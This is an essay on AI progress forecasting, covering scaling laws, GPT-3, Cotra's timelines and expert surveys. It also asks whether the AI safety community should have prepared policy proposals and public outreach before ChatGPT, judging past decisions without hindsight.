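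By this formula, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, and by the corresponding law for computing power, it takes about a million times as much computation. But before paying to train a larger model, a company could now estimate how much better that model would predict text, which nobody could do from the GPT-2 paper.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the laws and that the trends had to level off eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. Their equations contradicted each other beyond roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation and a trillion parameters, though they thought these figures could be ten times too high or too low. They also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and warned that smooth progress in prediction could hide abrupt changes in ability.

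Some people in the safety community knew about this work early. According to the paper's acknowledgments, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, discussed the work and gave feedback on drafts.

### What GPT-3 added

In May 2020 OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, an expensive follow-up to GPT-2 with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many. The power law for computing power held over another hundredfold increase, with only small deviations.

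GPT-3 could also learn a task from its prompt. A user typed in worked examples, usually 10 to 100, followed by a new case, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its parameters. Earlier systems had typically needed thousands of examples and a separate round of training.

| Task | GPT-2, no examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
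| Giving the last word of a long passage | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | Over 90 |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 4.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 36.6 |

The last row shows how the score on factual questions grew after GPT-2, which had been an open question. If the score had kept multiplying with size as it did among the GPT-2 models, GPT-3 would have answered about 89% correctly. If it had only kept rising by the same number of percentage points, GPT-3 would have answered about 10%. Without examples it answered 14.6%, so the cautious extrapolation was much closer. With examples it answered twice as many and came near the specialised systems, which neither extrapolation had predicted.

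GPT-3 still did badly at some tasks, including a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A bug also left some test questions in its training text, though Brown and colleagues found this had little effect on most scores.

No one could tell how much further the trend would go, either. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb, training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of the compute at which their equations broke down. A reader in 2020 could reasonably have expected the gains either to continue for another hundredfold increase or to shrink soon.

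### Cotra's estimates

Cotra wrote most of her report on when to expect transformative AI between the release of GPT-2 and the summer of 2020, and shared it that September. Like Carey two years earlier, she compared AI systems with brains, but she used the comparison to make a forecast. She estimated how large a model would need to be to match the computing power of a human brain, then used scaling laws to estimate how much training a model of that size would need. She then projected when someone could afford that training as hardware got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew.

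Cotra's forecast depended heavily on how long a model would have to work before finding out whether it had done well. Her middle estimate was several hours. A language model gets feedback on every token, which takes a person about a second to read. If learning to do science requires tasks that last an hour, each piece of feedback takes 3,600 times as much computation. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, so that factor alone would delay the forecast by almost thirty years.

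She also considered other biological comparisons, and no single one decided the result. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90% of her probability across them and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* reported that the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra herself summarized the forecast as about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Her announcement of the report, *Draft Report on AI Timelines*, described the numbers as "very much in flux".

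In *Forecasting Transformative AI: The Biological Anchors Method in a Nutshell*, Karnofsky called the biological anchors forecast the most informative one he knew of for transformative AI. Yudkowsky rejected the method and expected AI sooner, though he gave few numbers. The funder's most careful forecast implied only slightly more urgency than Karnofsky's 2016 guess of at least 10%, and it did not support the case for an immediate campaign.

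In *Two Year Update on My Personal AI Timelines*, published at the start of August 2022, Cotra revised her forecast. She now gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040.

The largest change came from reconsidering what AI would have to do. In 2020 she had assumed that it would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can, but she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly develop better ones. Programming gives fast feedback and there is a lot of code to learn from, so training on hour-long tasks, which takes more computation, might be unnecessary. She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Deep learning had not stalled, and progress on some tests had been faster than forecasters expected.

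Someone could have made the first two corrections in 2020, since neither depended on later events, but a careful person could also have missed them. Cotra listed reasons to distrust her new numbers as well as her old ones. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and she spent far more time imagining fast progress than slow progress. She expected the new numbers to affect her own behaviour mainly by making her speak more forcefully about urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy, and she did not propose a public campaign.

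### The forecasting contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley and one of Karnofsky's three advisers in 2016, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests, MATH and MMLU, concerned language models. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from secondary school to professional level.

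| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU were both above the ranges that forecasters had considered 90% likely. Progress fell short of the forecast on only one test, which measures reliability under attack, a property that matters for safety.

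The MATH result is a good test for outcome bias because Google published the record-breaking system, Minerva, on the day the forecasts closed. If it had waited until 1 July, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasts would have been too high. But the forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025, so they underestimated the pace of progress either way.

Part of the error may have come from small prizes, which averaged about $20 per participant per question, and from Hypermind's software, which limited how much uncertainty participants could express. But Steinhardt also paid another group of experienced forecasters about $2,500 for a separate forecast without the software's limits, and they too expected slower progress. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50.3% by 2026.

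People could learn from the surprise, though. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score that June was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range (Steinhardt 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did, but Hypermind's were again far too low on MMLU. In a separate tournament, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects at first gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024, apparently because they had missed Minerva.

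By July 2022, a strategist could know that professional forecasters had badly underestimated language models. It was less clear what this implied about AGI, because Zhang and colleagues had found no significant link between when researchers expected narrow milestones and when they expected HLMI. A program that can solve competition problems also may not be able to run a laboratory.

### Were AI researchers slow to update?

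Surveyed AI researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 738 researchers between June and August 2022, two years after GPT-3's release. The combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance by 2060 (or 2059, if we add the forecast of 37 years to 2022), compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey.

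The date for a 10% chance had moved from 2025 to 2029. Some of that delay reflects the passing of time, since anyone who gave HLMI a small chance of arriving by 2022 had to revise their forecast when it didn't. The curve fitted above to the 2016 answers gives an 18% chance of HLMI by 2036 once we exclude arrival before 2022. The same kind of curve fitted to the 2022 dates gives 20%. The estimated chance of early arrival had therefore changed by about two percentage points over six years that included the Transformer, the scaling laws and GPT-3.

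Other answers moved the opposite way. The date given for an even chance of full automation of labour moved from 2136 to 2164. The share of respondents who said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022.

After ChatGPT the answers changed quickly. In October 2023 the median for HLMI was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the year before.

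The drop in 2023 suggests that many researchers had been slow to react, because much of the evidence had been in print for years. They seem to have responded more to products they could try than to graphs of loss. But part of the change was a response to new evidence, since GPT-4 was much better than any system available in the summer of 2022. The surveys also remained imprecise. In 2023, researchers who answered in years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who answered in probabilities gave it an even chance within 34 years. That gap is larger than the change from 2022.

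The researchers were therefore probably too slow to notice how fast language models were improving, but the evidence on when human-level AI would arrive was still ambiguous. The essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* similarly concludes that the scaling assumptions in Cotra's 2020 report have mostly held up, but that its forecast date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

The table applies the earlier rule for when a campaign is worthwhile, with 2036 as the dividing date between early and late arrival.

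| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | Gain must exceed harm by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers, 2016 (HLMI) | 24% | 3.2 |
| Cotra, 2020 (transformative AI) | 15% | 5.7 |
| Surveyed researchers, 2022 (HLMI) | 20% | 3.9 |
| Cotra, 2022 (transformative AI) | 35% | 1.9 |

A strategist who relied on surveys had slightly less reason to campaign in 2022 than in 2016, and six fewer years for a campaign to take effect. One who relied on Cotra's forecasts could justify a campaign with only about a third of the benefit needed in 2020. But even on the survey's figures, there was a 10% chance of HLMI within seven years, about as long as a major law can take to write, pass and put into force.

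### Hendrycks's change of work

At least one researcher says he acted on the signs. Dan Hendrycks, who led the creation of MATH and MMLU and directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in 2023 that he had two reasons to expect a flood of public interest in AI. He had long thought that Google would see language models as a threat to its search engine once they scored well enough on MMLU, and by 2022 that looked likely to happen in 2023. Before ChatGPT, he had also been to a rich person's party where well-connected guests were becoming anxious about AI. So during 2022 he did much less technical work and spent the time on outreach and introductory documents.

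This is a later recollection, but his dated work supports part of it. In the spring of 2022 he and several colleagues ran a contest with prizes for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk. That June he published *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which explains to machine-learning researchers how to think about catastrophic risk. He also kept publishing technical papers, including one in June on using language models to forecast world events, but a paper usually reflects work done months earlier.

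So he was working on persuasion at least half a year before ChatGPT. None of this output shows that he expected a surge of interest at the time, and he has said that he can't claim foresight for his centre's newsletter, which began only in 2023. One of his reasons was private, since few people could have learned anything from that party, but anyone who followed MMLU scores and thought about Google's business could have arrived at the other.

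He also timed his work to events. He says he finished one paper months early and held it until OpenAI released GPT-4, so that more people would pay attention. He presumably meant *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which came out two weeks after GPT-4. In May 2023 his centre published the statement in which the heads of the leading AI companies compared the risk from AI to nuclear war.

The response to the 2022 contest shows what discouraged others from doing the same. One organiser recalled that most entries were poor, that nobody used them for direct outreach, and that many LessWrong readers objected that the contest was too political. When Grace published her essay on slowing down AI that December, she was still arguing against much the same attitude.

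### What to prepare by the end of 2021 and of 2022

At the end of 2021 a strategist knew about the scaling laws, GPT-3 and Cotra's 15% estimate, but Minerva, the new survey and Cotra's revision had not yet come out. On that evidence, a large public campaign would still have been a gamble. The case for drafting policy proposals was much stronger. Employing the three-person drafting team described earlier for a year would have cost little more than 1% of the grant Open Philanthropy had given CSET that August.

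The team could also have written more specific proposals than in 2017, because the scaling laws tied a model's performance to computing power, which officials can measure. A draft law could have required companies to report any training run larger than GPT-3's, which would have affected very few of them. Muehlhauser's worry that regulation might favour less careful countries still applied to strict limits on development, but much less to reporting requirements or public funding for testing and safety research.

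She should also have written down which events would make her go public. A MATH score above 50% before 2025 was an obvious candidate, because professional forecasters had predicted in 2021 that models would reach that score in 2025, and even Steinhardt had found that surprisingly early. She could have polled a few thousand people to learn which descriptions of the risk they understood.

Minerva's release on 30 June 2022 would have triggered such a plan. By August, when Cotra published her revision, the team should have been choosing among its drafts, showing them to legislators' staff and finding people who could speak well on television. By the end of December, a month after ChatGPT appeared, the community should have had a short list of proposals it was willing to defend in public and someone employed to defend them. Whether to start a large campaign at once was still a matter of judgement.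 A strategist who trusted Cotra's new numbers had good reason to do so, but one who trusted the survey could reasonably have started with a small campaign.

Policy proposals drafted in 2021 would have needed revising, since the best ask can change within a couple of years. But a safety researcher who worked at an AI company wrote in 2023 that he had expected the community's demands to grow gradually as more people agreed with it. If he had foreseen how suddenly interest would arrive, he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance.

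## Which criticisms of restraint hold without knowledge of the outcome?

Since 2023, critics in and around the AI safety community have said that it was unprepared for public interest in AI, spoke out too late and expected too little of governments. It is fair to say, judging only by what people knew before ChatGPT, that the community was unprepared and that some of its leading pessimists dismissed governments without studying what they could do. The claim that public warnings would have worked years earlier is much harder to support, because the events of 2023 are weak evidence of how people would have reacted in 2015 or 2021.

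### Why was nobody ready?

About seven months after ChatGPT appeared, someone who had read LessWrong for ten years asked on the site why the community had been so unprepared to talk to the rest of the world. The poster was asking about preparation rather than why the community hadn't campaigned before the public cared. They wanted to know why nobody had arranged media training, written explanations for readers at every level of education, worked out answers to the obvious objections or built contacts in politics. They also thought twenty years would have been long enough to train people and place them in key policy jobs.

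One reader complained that the post didn't flag its "massive hindsight bias", since the community might have prepared for many futures that never came. The poster agreed completely, but this conceded too much because only part of the post relied on hindsight.

The poster had assumed everyone always knew AGI would come from a few giant companies. Others replied that in the early 2000s people usually imagined one brilliant programmer in a basement, because they thought insight mattered more than money. The poster conceded that public policy would have made little sense against such a programmer. This is a good defence of the community's restraint in 2005 but a poor one for 2018, when OpenAI published its analysis of computing power and Carey calculated that the largest experiments might soon cost billions.

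The rest of the criticism requires only that people could have expected public interest to grow at some point, since they could have prepared without knowing when. Some did expect it. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that many people would become intensely aware of the dangers when transformative AI was very close. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, debated with Yudkowsky what governments might do about AI. Ngo wrote that publicising examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals would be an effective form of advocacy, and "one which we should prepare for in advance".

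Preparation was also affordable. Another commenter thought a large donor should have spent up to $1 million, several years earlier, on five to ten accessible books about AI safety and other catastrophic risks. One million dollars is less than 2% of Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET. This criticism doesn't depend on how things turned out, because if ChatGPT had never appeared, the donor would have lost only a small sum on books that few people read.

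The best reply was that the community had too few people. A researcher who was at FHI in about 2019 recalled discussing the growing hostility there between AI safety researchers and those in "AI ethics", who study harms such as discrimination. The researcher thought the hostility could well get much worse once worries about AI went mainstream. They proposed that people from each side attend the other's conferences and write papers in terms the other side would understand, but nobody had time. FHI also began testing which ways of explaining catastrophic risk worked well with the public, but the project received about a fifth of one junior person's working time.

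Even in retrospect, this researcher thinks they spent their own time on better projects. They also think Toby Ord was right to spend his time writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that people at the United Nations read. Both judgements may be correct, but they are a better defence of busy individuals than of the community's funders, who by 2019 could have paid someone to test explanations full-time. FHI had struggled to fill posts in 2017, so the search might have failed, but advertising the job would have taken little effort.

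Others pointed out that some people had done public work before 2023. Rob Miles had run a YouTube channel on AI safety since 2017, and the journalist Kelsey Piper had written for Vox since 2018. One commenter, who had worked in Washington for about a year and a half, knew 10 to 20 people there who worked on AI policy and had met about 100 more. Most had started before 2022. The commenter credited them with some success in restricting China's access to AI chips, though many officials wanted those restrictions for military reasons. So the poster was wrong if they thought nobody had been working on policy. But most of these people had ordinary jobs in think tanks and government, which did not include preparing explanations for the public.

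One reader denied that the community had failed. Since ChatGPT, newspapers had been sympathetic, polls had shown that the public was receptive, prominent people had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and the British government was paying for safety research. The reader credited twenty years of groundwork for this. This defence judges decisions by their results, just as the harshest critics do. By the same reasoning, a hostile reception would have proved the same preparation inadequate. The good reception is some evidence that quiet work had built credibility that outsiders couldn't see, but it doesn't show that a few books and a trained spokesperson would have been a waste.

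### Could the warnings have come earlier?

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), habryka and OliviaJ discussed whether people should have said sooner that they feared human extinction. habryka, who helps run LessWrong, said that for about five years people working on AI governance had usually been the loudest in urging others to talk less about existential risk in public and stay out of the media. They worried that the community would look like clowns and "poison the well" for later efforts.

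In habryka's account, many people stopped listening to this advice after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a huge fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a celebrated donor within effective altruism. The public warnings of 2023 followed, including the letter calling for a pause, Yudkowsky's article in *Time* and the Center for AI Safety's statement. habryka guessed that people could have spoken out at least a year earlier. He also thought there was a decent chance they could have shifted opinion in 2015, when Elon Musk, Bill Gates and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were already paying attention.

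He also offered a rival account, in which everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and officials would have laughed at anyone who raised the subject earlier. OliviaJ, who worked on policy in Washington, doubted that people could have spoken loudly before ChatGPT without the backlash they feared. She had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they mentioned existential risk, though she didn't give this much weight.

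The surge of interest in 2023 can't settle the matter, because both accounts predict it. Suppose we begin by giving each account an even chance. If the public had been ready to listen all along, a surge after ChatGPT was perhaps 90% likely. If people needed to see a product first, it was perhaps 80% likely. Once the surge happens, the chance that the public had been ready all along becomes

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53%

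It was 50% before. The percentages are only illustrative, but anyone who treats 2023 as proof that a campaign would have worked in 2021 has to explain why the surge would have been unlikely if the rival account were true.

Earlier evidence is more useful but mixed. The 2015 open letter showed that serious people could discuss the risks of AI without embarrassment, but it asked only for research. In a comment on the dialogue, Ngo observed that how seriously people take the risk mostly depends on how seriously they take AGI itself. His examples were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who began to care more about the risk after they took AGI more seriously. They probably would not have signed a statement published in 2021.

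People could have tested at the time whether respected researchers would sign a statement about extinction. In 2021, someone could have drafted one sentence, sent it privately to fifty of them and counted how many were willing to sign. A poor response would have done little damage because the statement would have been unpublished. We can therefore criticise people who assumed the answer without checking, but we can't say that the statement would have succeeded.

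In the dialogue, habryka also objected to people in Washington who recruited friends into policy jobs and asked them to play down their personal connections. This complaint is about honesty and doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If it is wrong to mislead an official about who you work with or how worried you are, it was as wrong in 2019 as in 2023. Both speakers were more sympathetic to people who left out existential risk because it took too long to explain.

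habryka and OliviaJ had only anecdotes about how common such concealment was, and some of it may have begun after 2022. OliviaJ thought that articles in *Politico* exposing the network had so far done very little to block anyone's work. Officials might have reacted worse before ChatGPT made the subject respectable, but the secrecy may have protected less than people hoped.

### Was it wrong to expect so little of governments?

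Ngo's comment on the dialogue also said that the community's pessimists had been "far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT". He added that he and others had predicted this beforehand, including in discussions with Yudkowsky. He was criticizing their forecast rather than the lack of an earlier campaign, since he argued in the same comment that the wave of interest in regulation probably wasn't feasible until after ChatGPT. But the forecast affected what people did, because someone who is sure that governments will never act has little reason to prepare advice for them.

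Another commenter, who had spent years recruiting for a secret research programme, replied that nobody yet knew the right level of pessimism. He still thought it quite likely that governments would do something catastrophically counterproductive within a few years. But he admitted that he had been generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, mainly because he knew of no policy that seemed likely to help. He had also disliked seeing effective altruists pursue positions of power without admitting to themselves that they didn't know what to do with that power.

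The 2021 debate partly supports Ngo's claim to have predicted the error. On 25 September, fourteen months before ChatGPT was released, he wrote that governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into reducing AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. He thought it plausible, but not likely, that they would match the effort against climate change. He expected people to find more convincing examples of AI systems going wrong, and argued that problems become easier to understand and publicise as they get closer.

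Yudkowsky disagreed, writing beside one of Ngo's examples of government action that nobody would even approach that level of effort before the world ended. He thought an international ban on AI would require credible threats of military force against former allies unless popular and elite opinion turned sharply against AI, and he was sure it would not.

But Ngo's document doesn't show that he was right about how much governments would do. He called his estimates of how much effort particular measures would need "wild speculations". By the end of the debate he had concluded that these measures needed too much effort to justify his initial optimism, and he raised his estimate of the risk from AI. His comparison with COVID also set a high standard. Governments spent trillions of dollars on the pandemic and closed schools and borders, and by October 2026 none had done anything comparable about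 AI risk. He gave no deadline, so the forecast could still come true. For now, we can say only that he expected more of governments than Yudkowsky did, and that their growing interest in 2023 was a point in his favour.

We can still judge how carefully people reached their pessimism. Carl Shulman, who also commented on the document, agreed with Yudkowsky that banning AI would be much harder than banning chemical weapons. But he pointed out that the most advanced chips came from a single supply chain, which depended on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print them. He thought that if ASML and its suppliers disappeared, the world would need between two and ten years to rebuild their capacity. If dangerous AI needed many such chips, governments would have something specific to control.

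On 4 October, nine days after his first comments, Yudkowsky wrote that Shulman's argument had changed his mind somewhat. He now thought that controlling AI chips might take only as much cooperation as the First World War, rather than the Second, but he doubted that the controls would last. The *New York Times* had described ASML's importance that July. Yudkowsky, one of the community's leading pessimists, had apparently formed a firm view of what governments could do without giving much weight to a well-known fact about the industry they would have to control. This was a failure to gather information, and it would still be one if AI progress had stopped the next day. But it is only one example, and he remained deeply pessimistic after the correction.

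The commenter who replied to Ngo drew a similar lesson about himself. He thought events had disproved an earlier essay, apparently Yudkowsky's on fire alarms, because AI developments had alarmed many people after all. He could know that only in hindsight. But he also decided to put less trust in Yudkowsky's confident statements about how the world works when no clearly explained model supported them, and he could have followed that rule in 2018.

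### Was the technical focus right at the time?

In 2024 an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts whether the community had made any big mistakes. Three said it had underestimated what it could achieve by winning over the public and getting policies passed. The other 14 didn't necessarily disagree, because the interviewer didn't discuss every topic with everyone. Asking people about mistakes also encourages them to look for some.

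Two of the experts suggested why the community had neglected policy. Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments, too little faith that people can solve coordination problems, and a dislike of consensus views. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought people had unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Both may be right about the motives, but people can avoid politics for a bad reason and still be correct to avoid it. To show that the community was mistaken, a critic has to name something better it could have done.

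A reader of the interviews replied that the technical focus might have been "rational and correct at the time". The reader estimated that the early members of MIRI and of CFAR, a related organisation that teaches reasoning skills, were about 1.5 standard deviations below average in political ability, which would put a typical member behind about 93% of the population. The reader thought they would probably have failed at politics and might have held more counterproductive events like the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, which the reader blamed for the founding of OpenAI.

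The reader's figure wasn't based on measurements, but in 2014, when MIRI and FHI did nearly all the work in the field, inept lobbying could easily have been worse than none. By 2019 the community could pay people who were good at politics, and did so at CSET. So while the argument is a good reason for mathematicians not to lobby, it is a poor reason not to hire others to test explanations or draft proposals. The reader's example also relies on hindsight, because Musk and Altman founded OpenAI later in 2015, and the conference's organisers could hardly have foreseen that in January.

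### Did the community already say too much?

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* makes the opposite complaint, that people who feared superintelligent AI inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that such AI was achievable and immensely powerful. It accuses them of now teaching Western governments the same belief. Five of the 17 experts likewise thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Concern about safety had played at least some part in the founding of all three.

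After OpenAI was founded, anyone in the community could see that a rich man persuaded of the danger might respond by building AI himself. From 2016 on, that was a fair reason to worry about loud warnings, even without knowing about ChatGPT. Flynn raised a related fear in 2017, warning that an arms race would be easier to start than to stop.

But the same evidence counts at least as much against quiet persuasion. Musk was already recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, so he needed no public campaign to convince him. Technical work had side effects too. The commenter who replied to Ngo listed the invention of reinforcement learning from human feedback among the main effects of people trying to reduce the risk. OpenAI used this method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make ChatGPT. The commenter was unsure whether the overall effect was good or bad. So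 staying out of politics was not a way to avoid speeding up AI.

Ngo later wrote that the most important lesson of the previous decade was how and why AGI companies had so heavily "captured" AI safety. People could learn how far the capture went only by watching the companies over time. But in 2017 anyone could see that two of the largest safety teams worked for companies they might one day need to criticise. This was a good reason to fund independent researchers and advocates, whether or not the companies later behaved badly. It is harder to show that ties to the companies caused the political restraint, since people without such ties gave many of the same reasons for it.

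*Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* (2025) argues for far more work on policy and public outreach, but a good case for campaigning about the AI of 2025 doesn't necessarily justify campaigning in 2016. One objection to that argument does apply to the earlier period. LessWrong's norms favour saying what is true even when that does social harm, whereas politics, according to the objection, requires at least leaving things out. If so, the forum was a poor place to find campaigners, and anyone who wanted a campaign before 2023 should have recruited elsewhere.

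Some people fear that advocacy since 2023 will backfire. In a talk on the movement's growing influence, Ngo argued that environmentalists had made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power, and that badly designed AI rules could similarly obstruct safety techniques or concentrate power. He offered the historical claims as deliberately provocative. His warnings support Karnofsky's 2016 concern about premature regulation, but they don't show how likely such harm was.

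The policy analyst Dean Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, but supported its successor, SB 53. He argued that early rules are hard to undo and that nobody yet knew how the technology would develop. For example, future systems might learn while in use by changing their own parameters, or they might just process more text at once, and each would need different rules. If that was a good reason for caution about detailed laws in the mid-2020s, it was a much better one in 2017. But SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Ball's support suggests that some people who reject an ambitious proposal will accept a modest one, and people could have drafted a modest one by 2021 without knowing what the next models would look like.

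### The outcome is still unsettled

Many of these verdicts assume that the outcome is nearly settled. No AI system has yet met the 2016 survey's definition of HLMI, which was doing every task better and more cheaply than people, although some people now describe the latest systems as AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, put the median expert forecast for AGI at 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's definition is demanding, since it requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Elsewhere the institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

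If AGI arrives in 2050, a campaign begun in 2016 would have been 34 years early, and people may praise the community for not wasting its credibility. If AGI arrives in 2028 and causes a disaster, people will probably call the same restraint a catastrophic error, even though those who chose it in 2016 had the same evidence in either case.

Political success has been just as changeable. Ngo counted executive orders on AI among the big wins that people working quietly in Washington had contributed to. President Biden signed a major one in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026 Axios reported Trump's view that a strong, smart president was the only "guardrail" AI needed. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, he announced that leading technology companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Someone who judged the quiet strategy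 by its results could have called it a success in late 2023, a failure in early 2025 and something in between by October 2026.

People watching the same events drew different conclusions. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, Nate Soares of MIRI and another participant discussed the new political attention. The other participant thought it might change how the world treated AGI, but Soares doubted that a shake-up could fix something so far from working.

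### "Hindsight bias" as an excuse

The accusation of hindsight bias can also protect people from fair criticism. Anyone who makes it should be able to name a fact the critic relies on that people couldn't have known at the time. For the 2023 post on LessWrong, one such fact is that interest would surge that spring. But people could have known that the public might one day take an interest, because Karnofsky and Ngo had both said so in writing.

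Public alarm could have come from a film, a fatal accident or a forged video in an election, and in each case people would have needed clear explanations, good spokespeople and some idea of what to ask governments for. The community couldn't prepare for every possible future, but scenario analysis is designed for this kind of uncertainty. Planners describe several different futures and look for steps that would help in most of them. One commenter paraphrased a friend with an excellent forecasting record, who complained that the community doesn't actually do this.

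Another commenter defended the community by saying that any plan for reaching the media would have gone out of date every couple of years, but that is a reason to revise the plan regularly. The same commenter said that for fifteen years ordinary people had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AGI, with no sign that this would change so suddenly. People had this evidence at the time, and it counts strongly against an early mass campaign but much less against preparing for a later one.

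Some people could also have noticed how fast AI was improving before ChatGPT appeared. One commenter recalled that he mostly ignored Transformers until GPT-3 came out in 2020. He changed his mind because it could learn a pattern from a few examples and write simple programs, which he said most people had thought impossible or far off. He may be misremembering, but the 2016 survey supports part of his account, since the researchers surveyed gave simple Python programming only about a 10% chance of being feasible within five years. Someone who was surprised in 2020 had more than two years to reconsider their plans before ChatGPT.

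Defenders of restraint can also rely on hindsight, for example by arguing that a campaign begun in 2021 would have depended on money from FTX and collapsed with it in 2022. It might have, but the AI safety community could not have known about the fraud in 2021, so the fraud can't justify its restraint. The community could have known that depending on one donor in a volatile industry is risky, which was a reason to look for several donors.
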